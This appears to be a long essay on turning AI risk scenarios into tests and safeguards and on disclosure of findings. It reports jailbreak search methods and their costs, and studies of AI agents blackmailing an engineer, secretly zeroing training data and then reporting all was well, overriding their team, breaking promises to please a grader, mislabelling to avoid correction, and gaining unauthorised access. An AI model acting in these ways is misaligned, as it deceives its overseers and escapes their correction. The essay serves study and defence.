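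Sociologists have debated the thinking behind such spending. Frank Furedi criticises "possibilistic" thinking, which starts from what could happen instead of what probably will. He argues that it lets imagination replace evidence and encourages people to organise society around fear. Lee Clarke, who studies disasters, defends it as a supplement to probability, since people who consider only what is likely will be unprepared for the worst. Both are partly right, because asking what is possible is a good way to write the list but doesn't work well for deciding which scenarios on it matter most.

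The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and favour measures that make society more resilient across many possible futures. The three scenarios at the start show the appeal of this approach. Suppose the company could spend the same money on a general safeguard, such as better logs and a quick way to disconnect any group of computers, and that this would prevent 20% of the fraud damage, 40% of the scheduler damage and 5% of the theft damage.

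| Yearly chance of the theft | Best specialised safeguard | General safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $8 million (scheduler) | $5.3 million |
| 0.1% | $8 million (scheduler) | $7.5 million |
| 1% | $50 million (theft) | $30 million |

The general safeguard never prevents the most damage, but in every row it prevents at least 60% as much as the best safeguard. The scheduler safeguard prevents only 16% as much as the best in the last row, and the theft safeguard only 6% as much in the first. A company that cannot narrow down the likelihood has good reason to choose the general safeguard.

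Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) took a similar view of AI and biology. They found it hard to establish how much AI already helps, but many were confident that people could reduce the risk meaningfully now, without knowing which route an attack would take.

The main reply to the critics is that rare catastrophes leave no record to count, so anyone who acted only on well-measured probabilities would never prepare for one. Jackson and colleagues describe this problem for risk modellers, who cannot validate a model without the events it is meant to help prevent. This is a good reason not to demand a track record before acting, but it does not make any particular scenario more likely, since it applies equally to every film plot.

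A second reply is that finding out which safeguards are general requires trying them on a list of specific scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks by attributes such as intent and reach, to find measures that work for every risk with a given attribute. It also traces individual routes to harm, to find the measures that only one of them needs. On this view the film plots are test cases. The company can check whether it could detect the copying from its logs if criminals bribed an employee with gambling debts, without having to believe that they will.

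General safeguards also miss some cases, such as a stolen copy of the model or a harm that leaves nobody able to respond. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for firm guarantees against harms that nobody would accept at any probability, and for probabilistic estimates of the rest. Few such guarantees exist for AI systems yet. Until they do, a specialised safeguard makes most sense against a harm that is irreversible, that general safeguards would miss, and that would arrive too soon after the first warning for anyone to build a defence.

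## Turning a scenario into a test and a safeguard

A scenario such as "criminals use our model to make a weapon" is too broad to test directly. An engineer first has to name the ability or tendency the scenario depends on, then design a test for it, decide in advance which result will trigger action, choose a safeguard, test the safeguard, and record what remains uncovered. Misuse scenarios mostly depend on an ability, something the model can do for an attacker, while misalignment scenarios also depend on a tendency, something the model does without being asked. Tendencies are harder to test because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

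### The price of getting past a refusal

Suppose someone who has a science degree and holds a grudge asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, and it refuses. The person tries one jailbreak after another and, if none works, switches to a rival company's model. For this to succeed, a model must know enough to help and have safeguards weak enough to get past. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of the leading models from four companies.

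A jailbreak counted as *universal* if it got a model to comply with at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Attackers working on a real project need many answers, so a trick that works once is less useful to them. The test had 72 requests in each area, half of them plainly harmful and half technical questions whose answers would be dangerous no matter who asked.

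The researchers built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Trying all of them on every request and all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so they screened each jailbreak on eight requests per area, tested the promising ones on 24 more, and ran only those that passed both rounds on all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Cost of finding one at random |
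|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 in any one area |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 in any one area |

The cost of finding a working jailbreak is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of jailbreaks an attacker tries before one works, times the number of attempts spent on each. This estimate assumes a thrifty attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, drops any jailbreak that fails a quick screen, and spends about a hundred attempts confirming one that passes. Ten near-copies of one working jailbreak lower the estimate less than ten different ones, because an attacker searching at random is less likely to find any of them when they are clustered together.

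The $14,200 is a statistical floor. If 1,000 random jailbreaks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 1,000 would fail (0.997^1000). The floor is the same for both models, so it can't show which is safer. It is above the $10,000 budget in RAND's tier for a lone attacker, but far below the $1 million in Magic's framework.

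Automated graders decided whether each answer gave real help. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the counts in the table are probably too low. In biology they missed a third of the successful ones, so a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't fully explain it, because ten of the expert's jailbreaks cleared the bar in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

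### A minimal standard and several layers

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, defines the test result that should trigger action. A model fails if any known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds tested can reliably get practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues stress that a model that passes may still be insecure. The standard is a low bar, but it is useful because a model that fails lacks defences that other companies have already described publicly and used. Its developer therefore can't claim that nobody knows how to do better.

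The recommended safeguards are filters on what users send and what the model answers, monitors that check the model's reasoning, detectors trained on its internal activity, and training the model to put its developer's instructions above a user's. These safeguards need to fail for different reasons. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were unrelated, but one disguise might get past all three if they check the same text. Detectors of internal activity are often harder to evade this way, because they use the model's own representation of what it is writing.

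After adding a layer, the developer has to repeat the whole test. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the expert's universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to none, but the number in each of the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. Random search is good enough to show where the weak points are. Across the five areas in Grok and Gemini, its success rates had a correlation of 0.93 with the expert's.

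The standard leaves out jailbreaks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more but can work better against strong defences. The test also excludes AI agents and models that anyone can download, and the researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. The attacker in the scenario was willing to switch models, so no company can solve the problem alone. Strong safeguards at two companies don't stop someone who can get past a third company's for $58.

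### An agent that turns on its employer

In the misalignment scenario, a company gives an AI agent a goal and access to company email. The agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, finds something embarrassing about the engineer, and threatens to reveal it. This can happen only if the agent tends to choose harmful acts, without being asked, when they serve its goal or keep it running.

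In 2025 Anthropic tested models from across the industry in staged conflicts of this kind. The plots, all fictional, included blackmail, corporate espionage and murder (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

A 96% failure rate warrants action without a carefully chosen threshold, but the choice of threshold matters when the rate is low. If a company decides to act on any rate above 1%, it needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. After only 20 such runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at the same confidence level.

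In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical account of Anthropic's repairs, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause before choosing a safeguard. They concluded that the safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it was ordinary chat, with no examples of an AI using tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

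They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took the harmful option, averaged over three staged tests.

| Extra training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| A much larger set of the same | about 1% |
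| A small set of chats in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because the training looks quite unlike the test and needed about one twenty-eighth as much text as the row above. In those chats, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate went back up to 19%.

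### A perfect score that means little

Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can improve its score without improving its behavior elsewhere. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test cut its blackmail rate almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

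Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the two released models that trained on similar dilemmas, so their scores are weak evidence. The later models' scores are stronger evidence, but a safeguard still needs a test that its designers did not have in mind.

Lynch and colleagues looked for such tests in the summer of 2026. In one of their scenarios, an agent works on a research project at an AI company. The team plans to train a model, and the agent believes the training will stop the model from withdrawing consent. The agent has objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, let the training finish, and reported that all was well. It admitted the change only when the lead asked a series of direct questions.

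Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6 acted in secret once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Several of those ten openly overrode the team, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of its 20 runs despite a perfect score on the blackmail test. Telling the team is much better than hiding the change, but open overrides would still be a problem for an employer who wanted the agent to follow instructions or refuse, and the blackmail test doesn't measure them.

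### Good behaviour for the grader's sake

A model might also pass all these tests through reward seeking, behaving well only because it expects a good score. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model would act just like one that shares the developers' aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader.

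They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style A and OpenAI's leadership prefers style B. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers calculate

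gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with the leadership.

An earlier version of the test, which described only one party's preferences, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. Describing two parties with opposing preferences removes most of that ambiguity.

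The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They began with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or European law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the preference for one side over the other changed comparatively little. These conflicts are a good control because a general change in how o3 responds to new documents should have affected every pairing.

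The next test was of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

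The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not make an honest model dishonest. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewards honesty. This is still worrying, since it suggests that the model's honesty depends on who is grading it.

The researchers checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, or had reasoned for longer and so remembered more of them. Neither these explanations nor the several others they checked accounted for the trend. But their evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the released o3 also had safety training. They needed many attempts to get the method working, so if it found no gap in a new model, it would be unclear whether the model was sound or had failed to absorb the documents.

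They suggest that a developer could repeat the measurement during training and treat a sudden rise in the gap as an early warning. This would be a sensible trigger because it compares a model with its own earlier versions, so nobody has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. But nobody has shown that it works during a live training run. The safeguard is also less clear than for blackmail, because training the model to behave well might only teach it more about what graders want.

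### Models with a planted fault

Højmark and colleagues also had to show that their method measures what they say it does. They couldn't do this with an ordinary model, because nobody knows its real goals, so they trained models with a known fault. Researchers call these *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

The researchers trained one copy of OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b to please graders, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the user-pleasing copy, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to the copy having learned its role least well. They may be right, but they also have an interest in an explanation that doesn't fault their method.

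Two models from another group, Redwood Research, were a better check. Both had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The gap was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version, compared with 2 for the unmodified one. Redwood also had the impression that its gpt-oss model had picked up the habit more strongly than its Kimi model.

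Researchers can also plant faults to test how well auditors find problems. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 faulty versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers used two methods to plant each habit and two more to train the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The agent had 16 tries at each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

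Using only ordinary chat, the agent found the fault in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the faulty model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but, on average, slightly hurt results with the harder ones. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

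The way the researchers planted and concealed a fault mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned model would resemble. If it is the hardest kind, a clean audit is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault. If a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a hidden fault, a clean audit by a method that finds 22% of faults lowers that chance only to 8%. A method that finds 58% lowers it to about 4.5%.

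These success rates do not measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model, because all 56 models have a fault and the agent gets ten guesses. In the terms used for threat lists, AuditBench measures recall but not precision. A developer needs both to act on an audit, and could measure precision by including some sound models among the faulty ones.

### The objection that the tests are contrived

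Few real offices would give an AI agent both a motive for blackmail and the material for it. Critics of staged tests also complain about how researchers choose them. The harshest version of this complaint is that researchers invent an experiment, keep altering it until the result looks frightening, and then publish it.

This is partly true. Lynch and colleagues say that they deliberately searched for interesting failures and often tailored details of their scenarios to the models they were working with. They warn against using their rates to rank models. Searching for failures can make the reported rate much higher than the average across scenarios. If a model misbehaves 95% of the time in one scenario out of 200 and never in the others, its average rate is about 0.5%, but a paper about that one scenario will report 95%.

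Researchers who stage such tests have several replies. A single case is enough to refute the claim that a model would never do such a thing. Penetration testers also look only for ways in, and their clients don't expect reports to list every defence that held. Some researchers say they choose experiments to match a step in an argument about AI risk, and also publish results that weaken the argument. Even rare situations matter at scale. If AI agents carry out a million tasks a day, a situation that arises once in 100,000 tasks will arise ten times a day. Not every failure is staged, either. Anthropic (2026) has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

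The 2025 tests were contrived, but they led Anthropic to a real gap in its training, and the better repairs also improved behaviour in tests that looked quite different. Even a scenario that never happens in real life can be useful for finding a fault and for comparing a model before and after a repair. It can't show how often the fault will do harm. For that, someone has to estimate how often similar situations arise, and a company's records of real use are a better source than a staged test.

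### What a fair test needs

A fair test changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Lynch and colleagues do this well in an experiment on AI judges, which are models that grade other models. Each judge read a transcript in which an AI refused an instruction, then labeled the AI's response compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always non-compliant. The researchers varied only a sentence about how the label would be used.

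Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its answers when the prompt said that "non-compliant" labels would help train such refusals out of future models. The rate was 16.7% when the prompt tied this threat to the other label instead, and 27.8% when the prompt left the sentence out. Reversing the threat lowered Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same each time, so the sentence must have made the difference, though someone can still call the set-up artificial.

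The experiment also suggests defining labels more strictly as a safeguard. Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7% with a stricter definition of "non-compliant", although the model then often declined to give a label. Other companies' models had much lower error rates, but this doesn't show that they are better judges in general, because the researchers chose transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong views. AI judges now do much of the scoring in staged tests, so researchers should at least compare some of a judge's labels with people's labels, as FAR.AI did.

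Researchers should also state their hypothesis before they see the result, and report how many scenarios they tried. Otherwise readers can't distinguish a failure found in the first scenario from one found after 200 tries. Højmark and colleagues come fairly close to this with Redwood's models. They expected the cheating models to have a larger gap, and they reused their earlier documents and training settings on models they had not made, so they had little room to adjust the experiment until it worked.

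Checking whether a model knows it is being tested is harder. The obvious method is to read its reasoning. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The suspicion made little visible difference, but 20 runs are too few to settle whether it matters. A model can also notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, though no grader appeared in the prompt or in its reasoning.

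A better test therefore gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. This is one reason the o3 experiment put its claims about the grader into training documents. When the researchers stated the claims in the prompt, some models recognised the test and sided with the users because they thought graders would reward that. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose main training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it. Anthropic has also studied a way to measure how easily someone can tell a test transcript from a record of real use. A high score would be a good reason to distrust the test's result, although a low score would not prove that the model had been fooled.

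### Thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks set out in writing how a scenario leads to a safeguard. A typical threshold names a harm and how much a model would have to help someone cause it. Of the frameworks that Zhang compared in April 2026, Magic's came closest to describing a test. The attacker it describes is an undergraduate, so a company could recruit similar undergraduates, give half of them the model, and compare what the two groups achieve.

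Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is also structured around threat models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary, has headings on misalignment in high-stakes settings, the production of biological and chemical weapons, and training that put a model's written reasoning under pressure from graders. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a test that finds no suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

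To guard against misuse, a company needs one threshold for what its model can do and another for how well its safeguards work. A model that knows a lot about chemistry is more dangerous behind a $58 safeguard than behind one that withstood 1,500 jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues note that models are starting to cross their developers' thresholds for high-risk abilities, so more now depends on the safeguards.

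Thresholds of this kind work less well for misalignment, because a model that recognises the test can stay below any limit on bad behaviour. A company can partly avoid the problem by basing the threshold on ability. It would then require safeguards once a model is capable of sabotaging a project and hiding the sabotage, even if the model had never misbehaved in a test. The company should write down either kind of threshold before it runs the test, because once it has a finished model and a release date, it will be tempted to dismiss a bad result as a quirk of a contrived scenario.

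## Deciding what to publish

A team that has tested its safeguards knows which attacks still get through. Its engineers need a list of those attacks to fix the safeguards, but an attacker could use the same list to decide where to start. A good scenario or failure story from the earlier stages of the work can also give ideas to someone who wants to do harm.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several kinds, which can come from specific data such as the blueprint of a weapon, from a general idea without details, or from drawing attention to something that experts already know.

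A list of AI threats usually contains no dangerous data. A criminal who reads "criminals steal a model" learns nothing about how to do it. The risk comes mostly from the ideas in the list and the attention it draws to them. Both are hard to remove because defenders need them too.

### Three conditions for keeping quiet

In their 2016 paper on malevolent AI, Pistono and Yampolskiy withheld any detail that would be useful to bad actors, was not obvious, and could not be fixed quickly. They were free to publish a detail that failed any one of these conditions. They also asked other researchers to publish concrete solutions before releasing the source code of anything dangerous. The request covered only source code, so a researcher could still describe a problem in words before anyone could solve it.

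The rule is a sensible start, but whether a detail meets its conditions depends on who is reading and when. The dentist's website, for example, shows patients' notes to anyone who changes a number in the address. The rule allows the finder to publish this flaw because, although it is useful to a thief and not obvious, it is quick to fix. But if thousands of practices use the same software, some will take months to update, and their patients' notes will stay exposed until they do. The finder should tell the software's maker first, which the rule does not require.

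It is also hard to judge how obvious a threat is. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 study from a drug company, described how the company's software could propose toxic molecules. Its scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health, and they wrote that the thought of misuse had "never previously struck us" until a conference invitation raised it (text reproduced by Ekins). The idea seems obvious once stated. An author who has been thinking about a threat for a year is probably a poor judge of whether others would have thought of it.

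A detail that is useless to attackers when it is published can become useful to them later. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles showed that finding a certain kind of mathematical symmetry would weaken a digital signature scheme called HAWK. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said that their result did not affect HAWK at the time. An AI model later found the symmetry. Van Gent and Pulles did nothing wrong by publishing, but an author can't always tell which harmless results could later become part of an attack.

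The condition about fixing is the most doubtful. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each day of finding a weakness independently. Suppose also that publishing the weakness halves the time a repair takes, because more people work on it and its owners feel some pressure. If the repair takes 30 days in public, publishing leaves the weakness exposed for 30 days. If it takes 60 days in private, the weakness is exposed only from the day an attacker finds it, which gives an average of

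60 − 99 × (1 − 0.99^60) ≈ 15 days

Secrecy is clearly better here. But if the repair takes 360 days when the weakness is published and 720 when it is kept secret, the weakness is exposed for 360 days with publication and about 621 with secrecy. On these assumptions, secrecy works best for problems that are quick to fix, which is nearly the opposite of the rule.

The calculation favours publishing because it treats every exposed day as equally bad, even though publication reveals the weakness to everyone and a lone discoverer may keep it private. If a day of public exposure does twice as much harm as a day of private exposure, secrecy is better in both cases. Secrecy is also better if publication does not speed up the repair. An author should therefore ask whether outsiders could help fix a problem before withholding it because nobody can fix it soon. For many problems in AI safety they probably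 could, since nobody inside the companies has a solution either.

### What software disclosure relies on

Security researchers usually compromise by telling a product's maker about a flaw first and publishing it later, a practice they call *coordinated disclosure*. The finder and the maker agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. Publishing after the repair lets other engineers learn from the mistake and lets users who have not updated know that they should.

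The practice relies on a responsible vendor, a possible fix and a deadline. A vendor who doesn't care will ignore the report, and if no fix is possible, the waiting period achieves nothing. The deadline gives a slow vendor a reason to hurry.

An AI threat may lack any of these. If someone finds a jailbreak for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can respond much as a software company would. But if people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot repair their copies. If a weakness is common to all language models, dozens of companies are responsible and many thousands of people run copies, so telling them all is close to publishing it.

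The fix is often uncertain as well. A developer can train a model until it passes the test that exposed the fault, but the model may still misbehave in unfamiliar situations, as Anthropic's blackmail experiments showed. This makes it awkward to set a deadline for publication. Publishing on the agreed date without a working fix helps attackers, but waiting indefinitely gives the developer less reason to keep looking for one.

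Findings about misalignment usually need less caution than findings about misuse. An agent that invents check-ups to fill a dentist's calendar will do so whether or not criminals have read about it, so keeping the finding secret protects almost nobody. The exception is a model that learns from what people write about it.

### Three disclosures

Three recent cases differ in how much of the software system they could use.

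| | Toxic molecules, 2022 | HAWK, July 2026 | Cryptography in use, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act | Nobody in particular | The scheme's designers | Everyone who runs an affected system |
| Possible remedy | Limit access to such software | Withdraw the scheme | Move to newer standards |
| Who learned the details early | A Swiss government laboratory and the journal's reviewers | The designers, academics, the US government and industry partners | The US government |
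| What the public did not get | Details of the method | Attack code for the larger versions | The methods, the algorithms' names and exact discovery dates |

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company, normally used its software to find promising medicines and avoid toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, its scientists set the software to look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The scientists grew uncomfortable and stopped without narrowing down the results or making any of the substances, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

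Ekins, the company's chief executive, recalls that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the paper before the company submitted it. The scientists had already removed some details, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. The reviewers could see the withheld method, so readers did not have to rely entirely on the company's word. Despite these checks, the journal accidentally released the paper before telling its authors.

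Withholding the details probably protects less than this care suggests, because anyone could download software similar to the company's. The idea was more dangerous, and the scientists published it deliberately. They got the attention they wanted, including a White House briefing and invitations from arms-control bodies. Ekins still asks in his later slides whether they should have published at all.

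The study also demonstrated less than many readers assumed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the study showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not that the molecules were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence, told Scientific American that things which seem possible in theory have repeatedly failed in real weapons programmes, and that new restrictions could be premature without better evidence. Her objection is fair, but getting that evidence would make the warning much more dangerous. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist, thought the scientists were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was possible.

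HAWK was a far easier case. It was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and nobody was using it yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, a practice target for researchers, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

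Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June and published it on 28 July, with a notice to NIST's public mailing list. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the size of its parameters would have repaired it but made it uncompetitive. The case had people responsible for acting, an agreed date and an effective remedy that did not burden users.

Keeping the attack secret might not have gained much time. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a person reached similar results later the same week, and van Gent thought that only one modest step had been missing. But an attack is easier to find once someone knows it exists, so this doesn't prove that someone would have found it anyway.

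In July Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with an immediate effect on real systems. It had no answer and wanted help from academia, government and industry. A milder version of the problem arose within months. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks that exploit such weaknesses.

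Nobody owns a mathematical method, so there was no single vendor to tell about the weaknesses. Newer standards do not share them, but every organisation has to make the switch. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have unusually good reasons to hurry, expect to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027. They gave no date for publishing the details. Their reasons for withholding them are fairly strong, since the details would help attackers now and most defenders only need to know to switch.

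Partial disclosure also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the previous week's warnings left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster upgrades, while another government statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Both could be true, but investors had little information, and Bitcoin plunged while cybersecurity shares soared.

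The government was also an imperfect substitute for a vendor. The NSA protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it could have reasons to leave a weakness unfixed. In this case it publicly urged people to upgrade, which suggests that it put defence first. Still, people in every country rely on the same cryptography, and the joint statement mentions no other government.

### Can a threat list teach a model to misbehave?

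Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. Some researchers worry about *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which a model learns from such writing how an AI is expected to behave and then behaves that way. If they are right, a published threat list could help cause the threats it describes, even if no human attacker reads it.

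*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and were trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

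The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between a safe action and a harmful one that would help it, for example, gain power or avoid shutdown. They based some scenarios on articles and wrote the artificial documents to match. They based the rest on textbooks and wrote no matching documents, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

| What the model read | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
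|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The results partly support the worry. Removing the discussion of AI reduced harmful choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook ones. The filter removed ordinary writing about AI as well as frightening stories, so we can't tell how much safety research contributed. Adding bad examples raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51% on matching scenarios and had no effect on the others. That rise is hard to interpret because a model choosing at random between the two options would pick the harmful one about half the time.

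Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the new scenarios and lasted through the kind of further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. After that further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Training on good examples also lowered average scores on ordinary ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

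The strongest counter-evidence also comes from this later stage. The model trained on extra bad examples ended up choosing fewer harmful actions than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out. But when they added bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the increase in harmful choices lasted. The order of the training data seems to matter, and they have no clear explanation for why.

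An earlier experiment supports the idea that framing matters. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on their tasks could become worse in other ways. Ordinary safety training improved the models' answers in chats but not their behaviour as agents. When the researchers used documents that separated cheating from other bad behaviour, learning to cheat no longer made the models worse in other ways. Tice and colleagues, however, found that their own documents about well-behaved AIs did not stop cheating from leading to other bad behaviour.

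None of this is a strong reason to stop writing about malevolent AI. The artificial documents came to more than 5 billion tokens, over 100,000 times the length of a 30,000-word threat list, which has about 40,000 tokens. The models were small, the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat each training run to measure chance variation. A current model that acts as an agent over several days might respond quite differently.

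The experiments suggest an easy precaution. Many of the good examples show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. A threat list could likewise pair each scenario with a description of what a trustworthy system would do. Nobody has checked whether this works for threat lists, but the descriptions would also help engineers write the tests.

Details of the tests themselves deserve more caution. Tice and colleagues warn that a model trained on detailed accounts of monitoring might learn to tell when someone is reading its reasoning. Developers can filter such material out of their training data if it is clearly labelled, but they cannot count on other developers to do the same.

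### Deciding case by case

Suppose a team discovers that an AI agent can alter the log its company uses to monitor it. The team can start by working out who needs to know what. The company that runs the agent needs the exact steps so it can reproduce the fault and check its fix. Other companies with similar logs need to know what kind of weakness to look for. Officials need to know how serious the fault is and when to expect a fix, and the public needs to know that such logs are unreliable for now.

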